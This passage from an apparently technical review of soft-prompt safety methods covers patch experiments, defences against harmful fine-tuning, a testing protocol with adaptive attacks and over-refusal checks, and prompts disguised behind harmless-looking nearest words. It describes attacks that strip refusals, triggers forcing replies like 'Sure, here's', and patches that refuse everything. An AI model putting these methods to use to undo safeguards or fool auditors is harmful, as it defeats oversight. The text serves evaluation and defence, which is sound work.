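The experiments covered toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests. For toxicity, the models wrote 25 continuations of each prompt in a set that tends to provoke insults. The bias test counted sentences with gendered words such as "he" or "she" when the prompt did not specify the person's gender. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and were given to models that Arif and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow instructions without safety training.

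| Test | Original model | Written instruction | Patch | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, Llama-2-7B (%) | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, Llama-3-8B (%) | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Sentences with gendered words, Vicuna-13B (%) | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers, Mistral-7B (%) | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The patches did far better than written instructions and often came close to the reference model. The exact toxicity figures are uncertain, though. Elsewhere, the paper reports a rate of 18 percent for a toxicity patch on Llama-2-7B with 5 continuations per prompt and 43 percent with 25. The loss in general knowledge varied by model. On MMLU, the two Llama models lost less than one point with their toxicity patches, while Aya-23 fell from 49.4 to 44.0 percent.

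The bias patch changed the model's generated text more than its word probabilities. A second measure compares the probabilities of male and female words and is zero when they are equal. On Vicuna-13B, the patch lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the reference model. The sample texts suggest that one way the patch avoids gendered words is by producing a stock answer that ignores the prompt. With the patch, Vicuna-7B continued both "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" with almost the same description of an outgoing friend who loves to travel, without using "he" or "she".

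The perfect scores on harmful requests are the least convincing results. Arif and colleagues trained this patch only on harmful requests with refusals as the target, and a patch can fit that data by refusing everything. They didn't measure over-refusal, and they ran their MMLU tests on the toxicity patches, not this one. The patch also stopped every attack in three jailbreak tests, but a patch that always refuses would do the same.

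The perplexity figures are another reason to want an independent repetition. For each of the three models in the harmful-request test, the patched and reference models' answers have the same average perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, to four decimal places. This would be very unlikely unless the answers were identical, but the printed samples differ slightly in wording.

### Several patches in one model

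A vendor that fixes one problem after another needs the patches to work together. Arif and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by correcting toxicity first and gender bias second. With the toxicity patch alone, 43 percent of prompts led to a toxic continuation. They then tried three ways of adding the bias correction:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Sentences with gendered words (%) |
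|---|---|---|
| Average the numbers in two separately trained patches | 100 | 60 |
| Freeze the first patch and train a second one beside it | 83 | 15 |
| Continue training the same patch | 58 | 3 |

In the last two methods, half of the new training data was reused from the toxicity task. Averaging fails because the two patches produce their effects with unrelated vectors, and nothing in their training makes the average of those vectors useful.

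Adding a third correction, for harmful requests, made the forgetting worse. With a single patch, 94 percent of answers to harmful requests were safe, but toxic continuations returned for 85 percent of prompts. With three patches side by side, the figures were 100 and 93 percent. The paper concludes that simply joining patches handles several risks, but the measurements support the more cautious discussion in its appendix, which calls the forgetting a fundamental limitation. A vendor would do better to train one new patch on all the known problems at once and repeat every earlier safety test before releasing it.

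### Moving the behaviour from the prompt into the weights

The teacher can also be the same model with a long written prompt. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trains one virtual token to make a frozen model match the output probabilities it would have with the full prompt. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the weights instead, so the model needs no prompt. One of its tests uses a safety prompt, but the data come from datasets for detecting hateful messages, so the test doesn't measure refusals.

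One reason to move safety behaviour from a soft prompt into the weights is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the prompt out. Training the weights prevents this, but the same person can still fine-tune the model on harmful answers until it stops refusing. *SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft prompt to prepare the weights for this attack.

Their method has two stages. The first trains a single vector, the Safety Guidance Trigger, that makes the frozen model refuse harmful requests. The second trains the weights to reproduce the trigger's effect without the trigger. For a harmful request $x$, the loss compares the internal vectors of the new model, $h^{\ell}_{\theta}$, with those of the frozen original, $h^{\ell}_{0}$, in each of the $L$ layers:

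$$\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\lVert h^{\ell}_{\theta}(x)-h^{\ell}_{0}(\text{trigger},x)\big\rVert^2$$

This is distillation too, but it matches internal vectors instead of output probabilities. The first stage uses only harmful requests, so the trigger may well make the model refuse everything. This matters less than it would in an ordinary safety prompt, because nobody uses the trigger after training. In the second stage, the model also learns from harmless requests with helpful answers, and another loss term keeps its vectors for these requests away from those the trigger produces.

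Shin and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model on harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's answers to BeaverTails requests that Llama Guard judged unsafe. Booster is an earlier defence that also trains the weights to resist such fine-tuning.

| Unsafe answers (%) | Before the attack | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
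| Original base model | 14.6 | 42.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Booster | 0.2 | 1.6 | 13.2 | 43.0 |
| Safety Guidance Trigger | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 37.8 |

The protection clearly delayed the attack, but most of it was gone after 500 steps. With other training settings, the share after 500 steps was between 24 and 30 percent, so the main setting wasn't the most durable. On Llama-3.1-8B the protection weakened sooner, with 24.6 percent unsafe answers at an attack budget of 100. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough resources may eventually undo the protection.

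They also tried an attack aimed at the method. The attacker trains a soft trigger that makes the model begin with agreement, such as "Sure, here's", and then fine-tunes the model on harmful data and this trigger together. After 100 steps, 0.2 percent of the protected model's BeaverTails answers were unsafe, compared with 50.8 percent for Booster. This attack ran for fewer steps than ordinary fine-tuning had needed to start succeeding, so it doesn't show whether the protection would have lasted longer.

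Both the learned trigger and the matching at every layer helped. After 300 steps, the full method left 8.4 percent of answers unsafe, compared with 19.6 percent when only the last layer was matched and 35.8 percent for an earlier method with an ordinary-text trigger. By 500 steps, the last-layer version was almost as safe as the full method, at 40.2 percent.

The protection somewhat reduced general ability. Accuracy on MMLU without worked examples fell from 77.4 to 74.5 percent, and further training on ordinary tasks raised it to 75.7. Shin and colleagues didn't report a test with harmless requests that look harmful, so over-refusal remains an open question for this method as well.

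## Testing whether safety behaviour in a prompt holds

Most published tests of safety prompts leave out adaptive attacks, over-refusal or both, so a developer relying on one has to run more tests. Reading the prompt isn't enough, because current methods for turning its learned vectors into words sometimes give a fluent description of the wrong task.

### Seven tests, in order

The developer first holds constant everything else that affects the answers, including the model version, the chat template and the sampling settings. Each test compares at least three conditions: no prompt, the best written safety prompt and the learned prompt. Random, untrained vectors are a useful fourth condition, since they can also change a model's behaviour. The test requests must not include any that the developer used to train the prompt or to choose between versions of it.

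1. Send plainly harmful requests and measure the attack success rate.
2. Send jailbreaks of types that the training data didn't contain.
3. Run adaptive attacks.
4. Send harmless requests that look harmful and count the refusals.
5. Test general ability with the prompt in place.
6. Repeat the harmful and harmless requests late in long conversations.
7. Remove the prompt and repeat the first test.

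The safety tests that need the least compute come first, because a prompt that fails on plainly harmful requests can be ruled out without a compute-heavy adaptive attack.

For a set $H$ of harmful requests, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge rates the answer to }x\text{ as harmful}]$$

where each term is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the judge. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured a rate of 6.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, who are a different group from the Zhangs cited earlier, measured 1.5 percent for the same model on the same benchmark with a specialised classifier. Other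 settings may also have differed, but a gap this large means that rates from different papers are hard to compare.

The attack success rate also depends on how many answers the developer draws per request. Suppose each answer to a harmful request has an 8 percent chance of being harmful. With one answer per request, the attack success rate is 8 percent. If the developer draws 20 answers and counts the attack as successful when at least one is harmful, the rate is 81 percent, which is closer to what a persistent user could achieve.

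For the second test, the developer should hold back whole types of jailbreak, as Obidov and colleagues did. Two role-playing jailbreaks may differ only in the name of the character, so success against one is weak evidence of success against unfamiliar attacks.

An adaptive attack has to target the complete system. If a router or classifier decides when the prompt applies, the attacker should be able to optimize against that component too. The attacker should get the same number of attempts with and without the defence, and the developer should report how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. Mo and colleagues' results show how much testing with only standard attacks can overstate a prompt's safety.

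Counting refusals by their typical phrases can miss over-refusal. A model may avoid the word "sorry" and still give a stock answer that ignores the question, as happened with one of Arif and colleagues' patches. The judge should therefore decide whether the answer helps the user. XSTest provides harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to test whether the model can tell them apart. The developer should also add a sample of ordinary requests from the intended users, to estimate how often real users will meet a refusal.

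Guo and colleagues measure general ability with three question sets: MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy. These tests have fixed answers, and software often scores them by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to those answers, so a model that would refuse to write anything can still do well. The developer should add tasks in which the model writes freely.

A prompt that comes before the text can receive a smaller share of the model's attention as a conversation grows, especially if training used only single short requests. To test for this, the developer can place the same harmful and harmless requests after harmless conversations of 1,000 tokens, 10,000 tokens and nearly the maximum length the service allows. The tests should also include conversations that become harmful gradually. A software fault may also remove the safety prompt if the server cuts off the oldest part of a conversation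 to save space.

The last test measures how much of the safety behaviour remains without the prompt. The developer should also check that every route to the model inserts the prompt vectors, since a forgotten internal interface may not. A missing prompt can be detected quickly by comparing the model's next-token probabilities for a few fixed requests with stored reference values.

### What zero successes can prove

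If an attack has a true success rate $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.03$ and $n=100$, this is 4.8 percent. A developer who sees no successes in 100 attempts can rule out only rates above about 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. This limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

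Even a low attack success rate matters when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of success, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. A hundred rewordings of one request provide much less information than a hundred different requests. Testing with standard attacks, however many, can't set a limit on how often adaptive attacks will succeed. A larger sample also can't correct for a judge that misses harmful answers.

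### Weighing avoided harm against extra refusals

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1 percent are harmful. A safety prompt lowers attack success from 40 to 8 percent and raises over-refusal from 3 to 11 percent.

| | Requests | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a harmful answer | 100 | 40 | 8 | −32 |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | 9,900 | 297 | 1,089 | +792 |

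The prompt prevents 32 harmful answers but causes 792 extra refusals of harmless requests, or about 25 for each harmful answer prevented. The percentages alone, a 32-point fall in harmful answers and an 8-point rise in refusals, make the prompt look much better because they don't account for harmless requests being 99 times as common as harmful ones.

If $h$ is the share of harmful requests, $\Delta_a$ the fall in attack success and $\Delta_o$ the rise in over-refusal, the number of extra refusals for each avoided harmful answer is

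$$\frac{(1-h)\,\Delta_o}{h\,\Delta_a}$$

With the same prompt, this number is about 2 if 10 percent of requests are harmful, and about 250 if 0.1 percent are. The prompt could suit a public service that attracts many attackers but be a poor choice for a company's internal assistant.

Whether 25 refusals are acceptable depends on what the model refuses and what it would otherwise reveal. Refusing to help with a recipe wastes a minute of the user's time, while refusing to explain a drug interaction could itself do harm. Harmful answers also range from insults to usable instructions for an attack. An average over all of them can hide the cases that matter most, so the developer should do the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

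The result also depends on which requests were used to measure over-refusal. Suppose the 3 and 11 percent come from a test set of harmless requests that all look harmful. If only 5 percent of the service's harmless requests look harmful, and the model never refuses the rest, the prompt causes about 40 extra refusals instead of 792. That is little more than one for each harmful answer it avoids. A developer who applies test-set rates to all traffic could therefore reject a good prompt.

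### Why a prompt is easy to remove

Deleting a soft prompt restores the frozen model exactly, with only the safety training already in its weights. Llama-2-uncensored, for example, would lose all the safety it gained from the two prompts of Adversarial Contrastive Decoding.

Whoever controls the model's input decides whether to include the prompt. On a hosted service this is the operator, so a user who can send only text can't delete the prompt and has to overcome it. Someone running a downloaded open-weight model can leave the prompt out without any data, training or further technical skill.

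Safety training in the weights is harder to remove, but later fine-tuning can weaken it, even when the new data is harmless. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a set of harmless general instructions and answers. Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models on school mathematics or on writing database queries. The table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI.

| Study | Further training on harmless data | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
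|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | None | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| | 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| | 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| | 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 57.9 |
| | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 9.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | 1.5 | 12.1 |
| | Mathematics, 20 passes | 14.5 | 31.6 |
| | Database queries, 20 passes | 45.0 | 52.8 |

The rise in attack success to 75.4 percent after 100 examples is probably more than careful fine-tuning would cause. The same training lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, so it damaged much more than the refusals. With 5,000 examples, MMLU accuracy fell to 28.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. LoRA did far less damage to both refusals and accuracy. Still, all the longer runs made the models less safe, and extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. When Guo and colleagues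 first trained Llama on 10,000 further safety examples, attack success fell to zero, but 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6 percent.

Defences that act during fine-tuning slow this process. Zhang and colleagues compared four earlier defences, and even with the best one, attacks on Llama still succeeded 25.0 percent of the time after 20 passes through the database queries. Their method removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, and they report that it preserves nearly all of the original safety.

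The damage is often easy to repair. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 10 safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Making the answer begin with "I'm sorry", without any training, lowered attack success from 59.6 to 2.1 percent for the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent for a version with 256. This suggests that the models could still detect harmful requests, but that detecting them no longer led to a refusal.

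Guo and colleagues support this by decoding the models' internal vectors into word scores at each layer. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose towards the output, but the scores for words agreeing to help rose higher. Copying the final layer's vector from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusal words. They concluded that the final layer causes the failure. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the word scores are computed directly from the final layer's vector, so copying it would transfer almost the whole preference wherever in the network the difference arose.

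A safety prompt might restore refusals in a fine-tuned model that still recognises harmful requests, but the developer would have to test the prompt again on the new weights and probably retrain it. Using a soft prompt for the new task instead of fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged, but the developer still has to run the safety tests with that prompt attached. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, plain prompt tuning made some models less safe, even with safety data.

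### What the nearest words reveal

Being able to read a safety prompt would be useful for checking it, especially for a customer who receives one from a vendor. The obvious method is to look up the vocabulary words whose embeddings are closest to each virtual token. Lester and colleagues did this for their T5 prompts, measuring closeness by the angle between vectors. The five words nearest a virtual token were often related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while the words nearest random vectors did not form such clusters. Prompts trained on BoolQ had many neighbours like "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of that dataset's questions are about nature or science.

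The words nearest to the virtual tokens seemed to carry some information about the subject. But the prompts made little sense as sentences, and in long prompts several virtual tokens often had the same nearest neighbour. An auditor can't predict what the model will do from a list of words that includes "science" and "completely".

The nearest words can also be thoroughly misleading. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts to do one task while staying close to a text about something else. They added a penalty to the usual loss $L(P)$:

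$$L'(P)=L(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E(\text{text})\rVert^2}{m}$$

where $E(\text{text})$ contains the embeddings of the chosen text, $m$ is the number of virtual tokens and $\gamma$ is usually 0.01. The texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. With GPT-2 Large, the prompts for judging film reviews were right 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent without the penalty, and their nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly (98.1 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap). A prompt that sorts reviews into positive and negative could thus read as an instruction to write a question, or as a piece of computer code.

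The result was similar on three other classification datasets. On the fifth, which classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86 out of 100. Prompts were easier to disguise when they were longer or the model was larger. With only four tokens, the overlap was below 60.

This works because many different vectors share the same nearest word. Suppose that embeddings were single numbers, with "refuse" at 1 and "comply" at 3. Every number below 2 would be nearest to "refuse", but the network could respond very differently to 0.5 and to 1.9. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for such differences. Khashabi and colleagues warn that someone could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words. The same mismatch can occur without any intent to deceive. Most of Zheng and colleagues' safety prompts changed the model's behaviour while their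 nearest words stayed the same.

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space separate from natural language. Every vector has a nearest word, however far away, so having one is no evidence of shared meaning. They argue that prompts nobody can interpret could make deployed models vulnerable to manipulation.

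### Attempts to make prompts readable

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, say a readable version of a prompt should be both faithful, meaning it has the same effect as the vectors, and scrutable, meaning a person can understand it. They tried to achieve both by searching for prompts made of real words, with a reward for likely text. With the small model DistilGPT2, adding the reward lowered accuracy on film reviews from 81 to 71 percent and changed the prompt from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which was more probable but no easier to understand. They conclude that readability and performance conflict, but they used old, small models and an imperfect measure of readability, so the conflict may be less fundamental than they claim.

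Another approach uses the model to generate a description of the prompt. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, run the soft prompt through the frozen model and copy the internal vectors it produces at one layer. They insert these vectors into a second text that lists descriptions of several other tasks, and the model continues the list. For a prompt trained on film reviews, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

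The descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks, and longer prompts gave clearer descriptions. The method also exposed a hidden fault. SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contains words that happen to go with particular answers. When a description included such a word, the model's predictions tended to favour the matching answer. A similar check could help a developer find out whether a safety prompt reacts to single suspicious words. However, the experiments covered only classification, and some descriptions were unclear.

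Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text. They made soft prompts for 539 language tasks, paired each with the task's written instructions, and used LoRA to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce the instructions from the vectors. They then tested the translations as written prompts on new tasks. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70, measured by overlap with the correct answers. The translations scored 0.22, or 32 percent of the soft prompts' score, while descriptions from Ramati and colleagues' method reached 13 percent of it.

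The 32 percent figure probably understates how accurate the translations are. On the training tasks, the original written instructions scored only about 0.2, so even a perfect description would have lost most of the soft prompt's performance. About 84 percent of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task.

The translator's failures are a bigger problem for an audit. Kongsomjit and colleagues tested it on seven classification datasets from outside its training data, and its descriptions included relevant classes for six. The seventh was a set of film reviews graded from terrible to great, but the translator's output described a task of sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. The description was fluent and detailed, so an auditor who didn't already know the task would have had no warning that it was wrong.

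The translator also learned to describe only what a task is, because its training data didn't include explanations of how a prompt solves it. If a vendor's safety prompt made a model refuse harmful requests on every topic except one, the translator might describe it in the same words as a sound prompt, since its training never required it to report exceptions. None of these studies tested a reading method on prompts trained to deceive it.

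Training a soft prompt inside a phrase can make it easier for the model to describe. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a web article with preliminary results, compares four vectors placed before the request with four vectors trained inside a phrase such as "Be ___" or "You should ___". Both sets were trained to make Gemma 3 4B respond as if it had read the instruction "Be concise." The vectors placed before the request closed 97 percent of the gap in output probabilities, and those inside a phrase closed 99 percent. When the researchers asked the model what the vectors meant, it gave muddled answers for the first set and "Be concise." for the second. Prompts for answering in Spanish showed the same difference.

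The third target was a literary style without an obvious name. The prompt inside a phrase closed 66 percent of the gap, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary prompt, and the descriptions included a real author and some invented characters. Three targets on one small model are little evidence, and nobody can make an untrusted vendor train a prompt this way. Developers could still use the technique to make their own prompts easier to check.

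For now, developers can best use a description to choose further tests. If it mentions an unexpected topic, they can send requests about that topic and look at the answers. A cryptographic hash of the file is more reliable, but its purpose is narrower. It can confirm that the vectors in use are the ones that passed the tests, but it can't reveal what a prompt does.

### Soft prompts as a measuring instrument

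The difficulty of reading a soft prompt matters less if the aim is to find out what a model can do. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring how accessible a behaviour is by how much learned prompting it takes to produce it. The measure counts virtual tokens, not training steps. If $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss of model $M$ on data $D$ after training a prompt of $n$ virtual tokens, and $T$ is the highest loss that counts as success, the distance to the behaviour is

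$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{n : L(M,D,n)\le T\}$$

A behaviour that needs one virtual token is close to what the model already does, while one that needs hundreds is far from it. If no prompt produces a behaviour, it may be impossible to elicit by changing the input.

One test measured how well virtual tokens could make a 410-million-parameter Pythia model repeat a nine-token phrase indefinitely. The loss was 15.5 without a prompt, 2.8 with one virtual token, 1.8 with four, 0.56 with 16 and 0.002 with 64. Of these prompts, the shortest that succeeds has four virtual tokens if success means a loss of 2 or less, but 64 if the loss has to be below 0.1. The distance therefore means little without the threshold. Where no natural threshold exists, Nordby looks for the length after which more virtual tokens hardly lower the loss.

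Chess needed far longer prompts. A 160-million-parameter model's loss on moves from real games fell from 2.40 without a prompt to 1.01 with 64 virtual tokens and 0.91 with 1,024, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the prompt had mostly combined parts of the network that help with surface features, such as chess notation. Loss can therefore fall without the model gaining the skill, so an evaluator should always read the model's output too.

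The method can also measure how deeply later training has changed a model. Nordby trained prompts to make a chat version of the small model TinyLlama predict ordinary web text like the original. The chat version's loss began 0.025 above the original's, and the difference was 0.009 with 64 virtual tokens before each model's input. The prompted chat model kept some of its chat behaviour but was more likely to comply with questionable requests, so the prompt had partly reversed the chat training. Training prompts towards harmful outputs in the same way can undo refusals in open-weight models.

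A developer could use the distance to compare two versions of a model before release. If safety training hardly increases the number of virtual tokens needed to bring back an unwanted behaviour, it has probably made that behaviour only slightly less accessible. The measurement requires the model's weights, so Nordby considers it most useful to the companies that train models and the evaluators they authorise.

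If a soft prompt of four virtual tokens produces the behaviour, four are enough, but a failure may only mean that training stopped too early. Nordby couldn't train to convergence on most tasks, and on a path-finding task the 410-million-parameter model did worse with 64 virtual tokens than with 16. Even when gradient descent finds good weights, it may not find a good input, and early prompt tuning often got stuck. Nordby therefore goes too far in arguing that the features of a model trained by gradient descent can't stay hidden from a soft prompt trained the same way.

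A short soft prompt that brings out a behaviour doesn't prove that the model had already learned it, or that a user could bring it out by typing. Genewein and colleagues' soft prompts steered even an untrained transformer, in ways that real tokens can't. An evaluator can check the first point by repeating the prompt training on a copy of the model with random weights, and the second by searching for a written prompt with the same effect.
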